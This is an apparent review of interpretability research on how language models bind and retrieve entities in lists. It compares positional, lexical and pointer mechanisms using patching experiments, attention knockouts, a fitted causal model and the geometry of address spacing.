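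The reflexive definition makes sense if *R* stands for a reference to the token "tea", so that the model still has to retrieve the word from that token. Otherwise the definition looks circular, since the variable already names the answer. It is called "reflexive" because the reference originates at a token and leads back to it. It is harder to show that a model holds such a reference and not simply the answer.

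### Why a name can't find an earlier word

In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" comes after "Tim", so attention can copy Tim's name into the state at "tea", where it serves as an address. The question "What does Tim love?" repeats the name, and the model can use it at the final token to find "tea".

"Who loves tea?" is different. To find Tim by searching for "tea", the model would need something about tea in the state at "Tim", and backward-only attention rules that out. The state at "tea" can contain information about Tim, however, so the model can go there first. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, it stores a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and collects it when the question mentions tea:

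| Step | By name: "What does Tim love?" | By pointer: "Who loves tea?" |
|---|---|---|
| In the list | "tea" receives Tim's name | "tea" receives a pointer to "Tim" |
| At the entity in the question | "Tim" already supplies the name | "tea" collects the pointer from "tea" in the list |
| At the final token | the name arrives | the pointer arrives |
| Dereferencing | the name leads to "tea" | the pointer leads to "Tim" |

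The pointer route uses two lookups, and the result of the first guides the second. Prakash and colleagues found the same structure using stories about beliefs, although the reference in that case was an order number.

The argument from backward attention shows that the lexical mechanism can't answer "Who loves tea?", but not that the model needs a pointer. The positional mechanism could still work, because the state at "Tim" can contain Tim's place in the order. The model could also copy the name "Tim" itself to "tea" and read the answer there. We need experiments to distinguish between these possibilities.

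### Four possible answers from one transplant

In the four-person illustration by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The counterfactual text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is about Ann. The right answers are "tea" and "pie". The experimenters copy the last-token state from the counterfactual run into the original run, and the answer depends on what that state contains:

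| What guides the lookup | Its value in the counterfactual | Where it leads in the original | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the order | second | Joe's clause | jam |
| Name of the query entity | Ann | Ann's clause | ale |
| Pointer to the target entity | pie | the token "pie" | pie |
| Nothing from the transplant | none | Tim's clause | tea |

The actual experiments used longer lists, and the places predicted by the three mechanisms varied independently. Patching at too late a layer would transplant the finished answer, so for each model Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked for the last layer at which the patch did not yet copy the retrieved word. In gemma-2-2b-it this was layer 18. When they patched one or two layers later, the model mostly gave the answer to the counterfactual question.

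The results depended on word order in the way expected from backward attention. The main alternative to position was the name when the target was the last entity in its clause, and the pointer when it was the first. Some clauses had three entities, and a question about the middle one named the other two, as in "What music did Mary play on the guitar?" Mary comes before the music in the clause and the guitar comes after it, so both mechanisms can work, and the patched models used both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in all the tasks and models they tested.

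A small effect of the pointer therefore means little unless the question requires the pointer. *Shifting Mechanisms* reports such a small effect in six checkpoints of models with 665 million parameters. After the patch, 47–72% of their answers followed the name and 1–2% followed the pointer. But the task was to say which box an object is in, and the text always mentioned the object before its box, so the name was enough to find the answer.

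### A pointer or the answer itself?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out a gap in their four-pair design. A model using the transplanted pointer would output "pie", but "pie" is also the right answer to the counterfactual question. The model would therefore also output "pie" if the transplanted state contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it.

To distinguish the two, they chose a counterfactual answer that does not occur in the original text. In the example, Ann loves cod in the counterfactual, while the original mentions only ale, jam, pie and tea. A state that contains the answer should make the model output "cod". A pointer to "cod" should have no effect because the word is not in the original text, so the other mechanisms should determine the output.

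Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a test using questions whose answer is the first entity in the clause, such as the person in "Who loves pie?", because the pointer matters most for that entity. When they patched gemma-2-2b-it at the last layer before retrieval, it gave the counterfactual answer only if that word occurred in the original text. When they patched one layer later, it gave the counterfactual answer whether or not the word occurred there.

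After the later patch, the model readily named words that were absent from the text. This is also evidence against the possibility that the earlier state contained the absent word but some mechanism stopped the model from naming things the text doesn't mention. Such a mechanism would have to act within a single layer, just where retrieval takes place.

A further experiment makes this explanation even less likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept the target word in the text but blocked the final token from attending to it. When they patched the last layer before retrieval, the model no longer gave the word that the pointer should lead to, but when they patched one layer later, it always did. A ban on absent words can't explain the failure, because the word was present. The experiment also counts against the idea that the model reads a copy of Tim's name at "tea", because the final token would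 then have the answer without attending to "Tim".

A similar test supported the lexical mechanism. Replacing Ann in the counterfactual with Max, whom the original doesn't mention, gives the final token a name that matches no clause in the original. The patched model then used position instead. With a patch one layer later, it again gave the answer from the counterfactual text.

### The routes through gemma-2-2b-it

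The transplants show which signals reach the final token. To find where in the list those signals come from, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the states at the entities. Suppose the original text puts the pen in box A and the ball in box Q, and asks which box the ball is in. The counterfactual swaps the two objects. The experimenters copy the states at "A" and "Q" from the counterfactual to the same labels in the original. If the state at a label contains the name of its object, "A" now matches "ball", and the answer changes from Q to A. The labels keep their order, so a lookup by position would still give Q.

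Two variants of this design isolate the other signals. The test for position uses a counterfactual that keeps each object in its box but reverses the order of the clauses. The test for the pointer changes the question to "What is in Box Q?" The new state at "Q" comes from a text in which box Q contains the pen, so if that state stores a pointer, the model should answer "pen" instead of "ball".

In gemma-2-2b-it, the states at the entities affected the answer through the pointer in layers 6–12 and through position and name in layers 12–19. The pointer's earlier effect fits the proposed route, because the model has to collect the pointer from the list before it can send it to the final token, whereas the question supplies the name.

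Attention knockouts then showed how the signals travel. Without any blocking, the model's accuracy was 98%:

| Blocked connection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final token to the query entity in the question | 37% |
| Final token to the query entity and to the token after it | 8% |
| Final token to the token after the query entity only | 97% |
| Final token and the token after the query entity, both to the query entity | 6% |
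| Query entity in the question to the same word in the list and the token after it, when the answer comes first in its clause | 6% |
| Query entity in the question to the answer in the list, when the answer comes last | 86% |
| Query entity in the question to all entities in the list, when the answer comes last | 90% |

Blocking the final token's attention to the query entity did not cut off all the information, because the token after the entity had picked up some of it and passed it on. Blocking this indirect path as well made the model fail almost every time. So nearly all the information the final token needs about the question passes through the query entity.

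How the query entity gets its information depends strongly on whether the answer comes first or last in its clause. If the answer comes first, the query entity has to read information from its own earlier occurrence. Blocking this connection did the most harm in layers 8–12, while blocking the query entity's attention to the other entities in the group had no effect. In "Who loves tea?", the token "tea" would get the pointer from "tea" in the list, not from "Tim". If the answer comes last, the query entity needs little from the list. Blocking more connections did slightly less harm than blocking one, so the difference between 86% and 90% probably isn't meaningful.

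The 90% result is good evidence for the lexical mechanism. Blocking the query entity's attention to every entity in the list leaves it almost no information about the position of its clause, yet the model usually answers correctly. The name alone seems to be almost enough to find the answer, unless the model computes the position at the final token.

The fall to 6% is limited evidence for the pointer, because the same knockout should also damage the positional mechanism, which has to find the query entity in the list to determine which clause it belongs to. The timing favours the pointer, since layers 8–12 are roughly where the entity patches located the pointer and mostly come before the layers for position.

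We also can't tell what the signal is from the path it takes. The box circuit in Llama-7B uses the path a pointer would take, from the label in the list to the label in the question and then to the final token. Tests on that circuit identified the signal as the object's place, but they couldn't have detected a pointer.

### Separate subspaces for name and place

Lee, Belinkov and co-workers looked for the name inside individual attention heads. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, they ask which directions in a head's query and key vectors make the two match. For a given property, such as the identity of an object, they compute

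Δ*C* = average of *q k*ᵀ when the property matches − average of *q k*ᵀ when it doesn't

Here *q* is the query vector at the final token, *k* is the key vector at a box label, and *q k*ᵀ is the table of all products between their entries. To isolate the name, they paired each text with a copy that changed only the object in question, such as "the pen is in box Z" instead of "the jam is in box Z". The box and its place in the order stayed the same, so the subtraction cancels them and leaves the part of the match that depends on jam.

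Lee and co-workers applied the method to nine heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that often attended to the right box in lists of nine pairs. Matching by order usually took up two or three dimensions, and matching by name nine or ten. They then swapped the corresponding parts of the keys between the right box and a wrong one. Swapping either the order part or the name part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

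So a box label's key contains the name of its object, as the lexical mechanism requires, and the heads use the name in addition to order. However, they measured the intervention's effect on attention, not on the model's answers. In the example they break down, order and name also don't explain all of the attention scores. They did not isolate a subspace for the pointer, and their questions asked for the box, which comes after its object.

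In Zhou's results on lists of four facts, the name seems to play a smaller role, adding little to the prediction of the last-token state. The two findings are compatible if attention heads need only a few dimensions of that state to find a match, since a small share of the variance can still have a large effect. The lists also differed in length, and Zhou notes that on long lists models use the name and the pointer as well. In the experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, these mechanisms mattered most in the middle of long lists.

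### What does the pointer consist of?

In the lookback that Prakash and colleagues describe, a pointer works only by forming a query vector that matches the key at an earlier token. A transformer has no equivalent of a computer's memory address, which leads to a location regardless of what is stored there. A pointer to "Tim" is therefore any information that makes the final token attend to "Tim" more than to other tokens. It could be the identity of the word "Tim", in a form that attention can match but that the later layers can't yet turn into an answer.

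The four-pair example favours this reading. The pointer to "pie" comes from a text whose second clause says that Ann loves pie. In the original text, the third clause says that Pete loves pie. When transplanted into the original text, a pointer that encoded clause position would lead to "jam", and one that encoded Ann would lead to "ale". If the pointer leads to "pie" instead, it must contain something that both occurrences of "pie" share, and the most obvious candidate is the word's identity.

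On this reading, both mechanisms search by the identity of a word. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, and the reflexive mechanism uses the word that will be the answer. *Shifting Mechanisms* groups the two as "semantic" because both rely on information about an entity rather than its location. They differ in what the final token must receive, and only the reflexive mechanism can find an entity that comes before the one in the question.

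The test with an absent answer shows that the model has to find the word in the text before it can say it, but not whether it finds the word with a search key or a pointer. A search key built from "cod" fails in a text without cod, just as a pointer to a particular token would.

Texts with repeated entities could better distinguish a key built only from a word from a pointer to one occurrence of that word. In lists without repeats, both always lead to the same token. If two people loved pie, the key for "pie" should match both occurrences, while the pointer should favour one of them. The model would answer "pie" in either case, so an experimenter would have to measure where the final token attends.

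Some indirect evidence suggests that a token can guide attention back to a name without containing the name. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens, but Not Without Attending to Their Context*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on prompts with one entity, such as "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" When they stopped the surrounding tokens from attending to the entity but let the final token attend to everything, the model gave a different form of the name almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell".

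In two of the five prompt formats, the model often failed to name the right person, and the final token's attention to the entity fell sharply in the late layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its former strength, almost all the answers referred to the right person again. Letting the surrounding tokens attend to the entity in only layers 5 and 6 also recovered much of the lost accuracy. Yet these tokens mostly did not contain enough information to identify the entity, except for descriptions that were both true and closely associated with it, such as "a physicist" for Einstein.

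This resembles the proposed pointer, which the model also stores at a neighbouring token in fairly early layers and later uses to direct attention. But when the prompt has only one person, a general signal to attend to the name would be enough, whereas in a list of twenty people the pointer has to single out one of them.

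## How do the three mechanisms combine into one answer?

When a model correctly answers "What does Tim love?", the positional, lexical and reflexive signals all lead to Tim's clause, so the answer alone can't show how much each signal contributed. A transplanted state can make the signals disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a large number of such conflicts to fit a causal model that contains all three mechanisms. It gives every item in the list a score, to which each mechanism adds its own contribution:

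score of item *i* = position weight × *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*) + name weight(*l*) × [*i* = *l*] + pointer weight(*r*) × [*i* = *r*]

Item *i* is the entity that fills the role in question in group *i*, such as the food in the fourth clause. The scores are logits, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The other symbols have these meanings:

- *p*, *l* and *r* are the numbers of the groups to which the position, the name and the pointer lead. In the four-person transplant, position led to "jam", the name to "ale" and the pointer to "pie", so *p* = 2, *l* = 1 and *r* = 3.
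- *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*) is the height at *i* of a bell curve with its peak at *p*. Its formula is exp(−(*i* − *p*)² / 2*σ*²) / (*σ*√(2π)), the normal distribution.
- *σ* is the width of the curve. It equals *α*(*p*/*n*)² + *β*(*p*/*n*) + *γ*, so it can differ between the beginning, middle and end of the list.
- [*i* = *l*] is 1 for group *l* and 0 for every other group, which makes the name's contribution a single spike. [*i* = *r*] does the same for the pointer.

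The position weight is one number for the whole list, while the name and pointer weights have a separate value for each group. With twenty groups, that makes 44 adjustable numbers, including *α*, *β* and *γ*. Only the width can make the positional signal stronger in one part of the list than in another. The area under the curve is always 1, so a wider curve is also lower.

### An illustrative calculation

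Suppose the right answer is item 10 of 20 and the position weight is 10. These are invented numbers, not fitted values. With a width of 0.5, the right item scores 7.98 and each neighbour 1.08, a lead of 6.9. With a width of 2, the scores are 1.99 and 1.76, and the lead shrinks to 0.23. If the name adds a spike of 4 to the right item, the lead grows to 4.23:

| Signals | Lead over a neighbour | Probability of the right item | Probability of each neighbour |
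|---|---|---|---|
| Position, width 0.5 | 6.9 | 99% | 0.1% |
| Position, width 2 | 0.23 | 17% | 13% |
| Position, width 2, plus a name spike of 4 | 4.23 | 92% | 1% |

After a transplant, the name may lead to a different item than the position does. If the name adds a spike of 4 far from *p*, position still determines the answer when its curve is narrow and peaks at 7.98, but the name determines it when the curve is wide and peaks at 1.99. So even a constant name weight can produce the pattern that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in lists of twenty groups. Position determined the answer almost alone in the first and last groups. In the middle, it selected the exact item in only about 20% of cases, and the name or the pointer often determined the answer instead.

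### Fitting the weights

Twenty possible values each for *p*, *l* and *r* give 8,000 combinations. For each combination, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interchange interventions on gemma-2-2b-it, using the task about musicians, their music and their instruments. They converted the logits of the twenty candidate items into probabilities and averaged them over the 150 runs. They fitted the weights to 70% of these averaged distributions and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

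The fit minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and the similarity score is 1 minus the divergence. The combined model scored 0.95, exact position alone 0.44 and a uniform guess 0.50.

The bell curve seems to describe the positional signal well. When the researchers replaced the curve with the positional distribution they had measured in the network, the similarity rose only to between 0.96 and 0.98. Using a single spike at *p* instead, while keeping the name and the pointer, lowered it to about 0.85.

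The averaging limits what this fit can show. If the network followed position in some runs and the name in others, the average would have two peaks even though no single run did. *Shifting Mechanisms* allows for this possibility and counts how often each mechanism determines the answer. But its positional count includes only answers exactly at *p*, and nearby answers can be classed as "unknown", so the count understates position's influence when the curve is wide.

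### Which signals does each question need?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also removed terms from the equation and measured the similarity again. The groups in this task have three entities, and the results depended on which of them was the target:

| Terms in the causal model | Target first in its group | Target in the middle | Target last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, name and pointer | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
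| Name and pointer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position and pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Position and name | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Name only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Pointer only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The pointer matters most when the target comes first. Removing it lowers the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the name makes almost no difference. When the target comes last, the name matters most and the pointer adds little. Backward-only attention would produce this pattern. For targets in the middle, either signal can partly replace the other. Position matters equally in all three cases.

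Some of the scores for the name or the pointer alone are lower than those for a uniform guess. A model with a single term could match the uniform guess by setting its weights to zero, so these scores can't be the best that one signal could achieve. The comparisons that remove only one term are more informative.

For targets in the middle, the fitted name and pointer weights were lowest at the beginning of the list, roughly constant through the middle and higher still at the end. The pointer weights were slightly larger than the name weights.

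### When signals agree or compete

The equation adds the three contributions, but in the network they also affect one another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept the position *p* at 6 and the pointer *r* at 14, moved the name *l* along the list and looked at the average logits. When the name led to a group near 6, the name's peak grew and the positional peak shrank, but neither changed when it led to a group far from 6. When the name led to a group near 14, the pointer suppressed the name's peak.

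Addition explains part of this, because a spike on the slope of the bell curve starts from a higher base. But it can't explain why the positional peak shrinks or why the pointer suppresses the name. The softmax lowers some probabilities when others rise, but it can't explain these effects either, because they appear in the logits. No term in the equation depends on the distance between *p*, *l* and *r*, so the causal model leaves these interactions out. Its high similarity suggests that they have only a modest effect on the average distribution.

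Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested what happens when signals agree. They made position and pointer lead to the same item for first-place targets, and did the same with position and name for last-place targets. In both cases, the patched gemma-2-2b-it consistently gave that item. This setup is closer to ordinary use, where all the signals come from the same question. The positional curve then only has to favour the right part of the list, because a sharp name or pointer signal can pick out the item within it.

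### Other models, tasks and prompts

The patching pattern appeared in all nine models, which range from 2 to 72 billion parameters. In each, position dominated for the first and last groups, and the other signals mattered more for the groups in between. In the Qwen family, position had a stronger effect in larger models. The pattern also held on all ten tasks in gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it, and it remained when each clause used one of twelve different phrasings.

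The evidence for the equation is narrower. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report fits for the same two models on the music task and a sports task, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.96. The weights differed between the models. On the music task, removing the pointer for first-place targets lowered the similarity to 0.69 in Gemma but only to 0.86 in Qwen. Position alone also scored higher in Qwen, between 0.78 and 0.86. The form of the equation may therefore be more general than any particular set of weights.

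A few examples in the prompt may also change how a model uses position. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied texts in which a sentence removes an object from a box. In Gemma models, a removal from one box also lowered the model's scores for objects in other boxes, and the size of the effect depended on where the box in question stood in the text. With two worked examples in the prompt, this position-dependent effect largely disappeared, though the task differs from looking up an entity in a fixed list.

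### Order and name in the same attention head

Transplanting a whole state shows which signals influence the answer but not where the network combines them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, from February 2026, found separate directions for order and name in nine attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An attention score is a dot product between a query and a key, so splitting the query into parts also splits the score:

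attention score = order part + name part + remainder

The evidence for the combined causal model comes from swapping parts of the keys between boxes. Swapping both parts moved more attention than swapping either one alone, so these heads use both signals. This makes it less likely that the mixture exists only in averages over many runs. That the parts add up is not evidence for the model, because this split is always possible.

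Lee and co-workers first checked their method on small attention heads they had trained to find an item by two known properties. When a head had enough dimensions for both properties, the method recovered the right number for each. When a head had too few, it compressed the two properties into overlapping directions, which the method couldn't cleanly separate. Exchanging both properties moved all the attention in these small heads. In Llama, some attention stayed on the original box, so Llama's heads probably also use signals that the method didn't isolate. The pointer could be one of these signals, although it usually matters little for the last entity in a clause, which is what these questions asked for.

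Lee and co-workers estimated the order directions from texts that always asked about the same object, but the directions also worked for questions about other objects. The match by order therefore doesn't depend on a particular name, which is consistent with the order signal that Zhou moved between texts.

When each part's contribution to the attention score was calculated at every token in one prompt, the name part contributed more than the order part, but this may only reflect its larger number of dimensions. Each part also gave some score to a different wrong box. Adding signals with different errors can help a model, because the right box gets support from both signals while each wrong box gets it from only one. A single example can't show how often this happens.

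However, the combined causal model describes the final answer, while these scores describe where one head attends. Several heads contribute to the answer, each with its own softmax, so the weights in the equation don't directly correspond to the parts of any one head's attention score.

### Does a question find a fact by order or by name?

Zhou concludes that models represent the fact in question by its order of mention and not by the name in the question. This could still be consistent with the combined causal model, which gives the name its own weight in determining the answer. Much of Zhou's evidence concerns how the last-token state is organised, and even a small part of that state can have a large effect on the answer.

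Zhou's transplants between texts can't settle the question, because a name or a pointer from the donor text matches nothing in the receiving text. In the equation, both spikes disappear:

score of item *i* = position weight × *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*)

The combined model therefore also predicts that the answer will follow the donor's place in the order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed this when they changed the donor text so that its query entity or its target did not appear in the receiving text.

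Adding an ordinal vector is a different test, because it keeps the original state and changes only part of it. Suppose the question is about Petra, whose fact comes first, and the vector moves the order signal from the first fact to the second. Any signal for Petra's name is still there and still leads to the first fact. Leaving out the pointer, which adds little when the food comes last in its clause, the model should switch to the second food only if

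position weight × (height at *p* − height one place away) > name weight(1)

With the invented numbers from the calculation above, the narrow curve gives 6.9 on the left, enough to overcome a name weight of 4, but the wide curve gives only 0.23. Zhou's success rate of 84.1% in Qwen is therefore good evidence that, in lists of four facts, order usually outweighs whatever name signal remains in that state, but it doesn't show that there is no such signal. The lower rates in Gemma and Llama are compatible with a stronger one.

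The name could also help explain why whole donor states worked better than ordinal vectors. On the same prompts, donor states selected the designated fact 25 to 28 percentage points more often in all three models. A donor state replaces the receiving text's name signal with one that matches nothing, while an ordinal vector leaves the original signal in place, where it can compete with the vector. But a donor state also keeps order information that Zhou's averaging of many states into a vector removes, and this could produce the same gap.

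The failures could help distinguish between the two explanations. If Petra's name keeps the answer from changing, the model should mostly keep giving Petra's own food. If the vector is imprecise, more of the wrong answers should be foods from elsewhere in the list. A more direct test would apply the three-way transplant of Gur-Arieh and colleagues to Zhou's lists, using donor texts with the same people and foods in a different order.

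Zhou's comparison between order and name also leaves out the pointer. In Gemma, the identity of the requested food explained much of the variance at the layer where Zhou intervened, but the state was barely aligned with the direction that raises that food's logit (cosine 0.02). A pointer built from the word's identity would produce this pattern, since it would identify the food before the model could output it. The result could also reflect an early stage of the answer, because the shared order signal stops working one layer later.

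List length probably accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, but most of Zhou's tests used four facts, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues mainly used twenty groups. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the length from three to twenty groups, position remained effective at both ends of the list but lost influence in the middle as the list grew. In Zhou's tests of longer lists, the ordinal vector's success rate in Qwen fell from 75.6% with four facts to 33.7% with eight. Replacing the state with the one the receiving text itself produces for the designated question still worked well at every length. That replacement changes the name and pointer as well as the order signal. The gap between the two methods could therefore widen because the model relies more on names and pointers in longer lists. It could also widen because the order signals for neighbouring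 facts become harder to tell apart.

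## Why does the order signal blur in the middle of a list?

In lists of twenty entity groups, position controls the answer after a transplant at both ends of the list, but in the middle it selects the exact item in only about 20% of cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that middle answers that don't match the position, name or pointer become rarer with distance from the indicated place, so the state still contains a rough location.

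All nine models produced this scatter. The scatter remained even when the researchers made sure that the name and pointer signals matched nothing in the text, so competition from those signals can't be its only cause.

The order signal blurs more as the list grows from three to twenty groups, in both gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it. *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger) reports that ordinary accuracy stays above 98% even as the models rely less on position. A blurred order signal therefore doesn't cause wrong answers as long as the name or the pointer can make up for it.

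### Can a probe tell the groups apart?

A transplant tests how the model uses a state, so the blur could arise only during that use and not in the state itself. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues collected states at the entity tokens and the final token, in every layer, for lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. They trained linear probes to predict the group's number from these states. The probes easily separated the first and last groups but often confused the middle ones, and they did worse on longer lists. The middle groups also overlap in principal component plots of the entity states for lists of 20 groups.

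The entity tokens come before the question, and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the question can't have caused the overlap there. At least part of the blur therefore arises while the model reads the list.

Some of the probe's difficulty comes from the task. A random guess is right 20% of the time with five groups and 5% of the time with twenty, so accuracy would probably fall with *n* even if the states were equally distinct. The probe can also confuse a middle group with neighbours on both sides, while the first and last groups have only one neighbour. A linear probe could miss information that the states encode nonlinearly, but attention heads compare states through dot products and may be unable to use that information either.

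### Crowded addresses

Zhou offers a geometric explanation. In lists of up to eight facts, the fact addresses form a chain in order of mention, and neighboring addresses are closer together later in the chain. In eight-fact lists, the distance between the last two addresses was 0.44 times the distance between the first two in Qwen, 0.13 times in Gemma and 0.25 times in Llama.

The chain occupies a small part of the available space. Eight addresses could spread over seven dimensions, but two dimensions accounted for 58%, 84% and 77% of their variance in the three models. Texts about different relations also share nearly the same address subspace, so the crowding isn't specific to sentences about eating.

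Earlier addresses keep nearly the same spacing as facts are added. Zhou cut eight-fact lists short after two to eight facts and measured the addresses again. Excluding the last fact of each shortened list, the vector from the first address to a later one kept its direction (median cosine 0.99), and its length changed by at most 8%. In Gemma, the second, third and fourth gaps were about 0.64, 0.42 and 0.19 times the first gap at every list length. A gap's place in the order predicted its size well, but its distance from the end of the list did not.

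These fixed gaps could still explain why lookup gets worse in the middle as lists grow. The middle item is third in a list of five but around tenth in a list of twenty. If the gaps keep shrinking along the list, the tenth item has closer neighbours than the third. But nobody has measured the chain beyond eight facts, so this is an extrapolation.

Language models represent only some ordered quantities as a neat chain. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric magnitude in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found one-dimensional curves where the token itself determines the quantity, but higher-dimensional or incoherent representations where the model must combine information across positions or extract meaning. Order of mention requires combining information across the text, which may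 be one reason why two dimensions leave 42% of the variance among Qwen's eight addresses unexplained.

### The spacing bound

Zhou also derives how crowding should affect lookup. Suppose an ordinal vector moves the state exactly to the intended address, apart from random noise of size *σ* in every direction, and the model then reads the fact whose address is nearest. It reads a wrong fact only if the noise carries the state more than halfway to another address. If *d* is the distance to the nearest other address, then

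1 − (*n* − 1) × *T*(*d*/2*σ*) ≤ chance of reaching the fact ≤ 1 − *T*(*d*/2*σ*)

Here *T*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. The upper bound counts only errors toward the nearest address. The lower bound assumes the worst case, in which all *n* − 1 other addresses are equally near and their error probabilities add up. Both bounds rise with *d*.

For an example with eight facts, take the first gap as the unit of distance and let the noise be a quarter of it. That noise level is invented, but the two distances match the first and last gaps in Gemma:

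| Distance to nearest address | Chance of noise crossing halfway | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.13 | 40% | none | 60% |

For the close pair, the lower bound is negative, so it gives no guarantee. The upper bound can also be far too high. If a fact has a neighbour at distance 0.13 on each side along a straight line, noise in either direction causes an error, and the chance of reaching the fact falls to about 21%.

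*Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (2022) applies the same reasoning to neural codes. It estimates the rate of binding errors by multiplying the number of confusable alternatives by the chance that noise pushes a representation more than halfway to one of them.

The measured rates fit the prediction. After Zhou removed the average differences between models, the distance to the nearest address explained 82% of the variance in how often the ordinal vector reached a fact, across 54 addresses from three models and three list lengths. But both this distance and the success rate tend to fall along the list, so any other factor that weakens in the same way would produce a similar correlation.

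An earlier experiment by Feng and Steinhardt changed the distance between labels directly. They gave LLaMA-13b a text with two pairs and subtracted the vectors that distinguish the two binding labels, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new labels, made by combining label vectors from a three-pair text in various proportions. Accuracy was near 50%, or chance, when the two new labels were close together, and consistently high when they were far apart. The text had two pairs throughout, so neither list length nor order can explain the difference. However, these labels were at the people and countries in the text, whereas Zhou's addresses are at the end of the question.

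### The first fact and the last group

Zhou's edits worked most often on the first fact, succeeding in 82–95% of cases in Qwen. Success fell toward the middle and rose slightly at the last fact in eight of nine combinations of model and list length. But in the transplants of twenty groups, the order signal was about as reliable for the last group as for the first.

The shrinking gaps explain why the first fact is easier to retrieve, but they don't explain strong retrieval at the end of the list. Zhou describes the addresses as crowding in the middle, yet the measured gaps were still short at the end. If spacing alone determined retrieval, the last fact should be among the hardest to retrieve.

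The last fact does have the advantage that nothing follows it. In the example with gaps of 0.13, a fact with one neighbour has a 60% chance of being reached, and a fact between two neighbours has a 21% chance. This could produce a rise at the end even if the last gap doesn't widen. A recurrent network in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) provides a parallel. Its position code shrinks along a word, so the last phoneme leaves the weakest trace, but no later phoneme interferes with it. The parallel is loose because a recurrent network keeps updating one state, while a transformer keeps a separate state for every token.

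The last address may also differ slightly from the others. In the shortened lists, the fact that now came last lay in a somewhat different direction than when more facts followed it, with median cosines of 0.91 in Qwen, 0.97 in Gemma and 0.94 in Llama. In Llama, the gap before it was also wider, by 0.075 of the first gap. These effects are small, and they would have to be larger in lists of twenty to explain why the probes found the last group so distinct.

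The difference in methods could explain part of the disagreement, since an ordinal vector leaves any name signal in place while a transplant replaces it. Running both interventions on the same eight-item lists would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method and how much from list length.

### A broad signal or a misplaced one?

The averaged results could arise in two ways. The state might indicate a broad region on every input, so that items 9, 10 and 11 all match it. Or it might indicate one item sharply on each input, but sometimes the wrong one.

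Suppose the correct place is 10. With a broad signal, each run might give items 9, 10 and 11 probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. With a misplaced signal, the model might be certain of item 9 in 30% of runs, of item 10 in 40% and of item 11 in 30%. The average probabilities are the same in both cases. The bell curve in the combined model describes averages over many runs, and a table of the probes' errors pools many texts, so neither can distinguish the two cases.

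The two descriptions do predict different behaviour in individual runs:

- **Broad signal:** The probabilities are spread over several neighbours in nearly every run. The most likely item should be the correct one unless something else tips the balance, such as a slight preference for one of the words. Changing an irrelevant word could then change the answer.
- **Misplaced signal:** Nearly all the probability is on one item, including in runs where that item is wrong. Small changes to the wording should rarely matter unless they also change the index.

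The signal must vary between runs to produce the scattered answers. If every run had the same smooth curve centred on item 10, the model's top choice would always be item 10. When the signal is broad, a small variation can be enough to change the top choice.

High accuracy on ordinary questions is some evidence against frequent, sharp misplacements. In the earlier invented example of the combined model, a narrow positional peak adds 7.98 to one item and a name adds 4. If the peak lands one place too far, the wrong item scores 7.98 and the right one 5.08, so the model answers wrongly despite the name. A broad peak adds 1.99 at its centre and 1.76 next to it, so even if it lands one place too far, the name gives the right item a much higher score. If sharp misplacements were common and strong, accuracy should fall in the middle of the list, but it stays above 98%. This isn't conclusive, since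 the peak could be sharp but weaker than the name, or the transplant itself could cause misplacements that don't occur in ordinary use.

Crowded addresses could produce either pattern. If the model reads only the nearest address, as the spacing bound assumes, noise leads it to a definite wrong fact. But attention can divide its weight among several tokens, which produces a broad signal if neighbouring addresses match almost equally well. The probability distributions from single runs, before averaging, would show which is closer to the truth.

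### What filler does to the signal

Lists of bare clauses are unusual texts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested lists with filler. They wrote 1,000 sentences that mention no entities to track, such as "this is a known fact", and inserted up to 500 tokens of them between neighbouring groups. They report results for gemma-2-2b-it on the box task.

The mixture of mechanisms changed little at first, even when filler made the text ten times as long. With more filler, the name had less effect on the answer, while exact position and nearby places had slightly more. These effects are shares of the patched model's answers, so when the name's share shrinks, the others can grow without any improvement in the order signal. The answers around the indicated place also became more scattered. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list,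 except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half.

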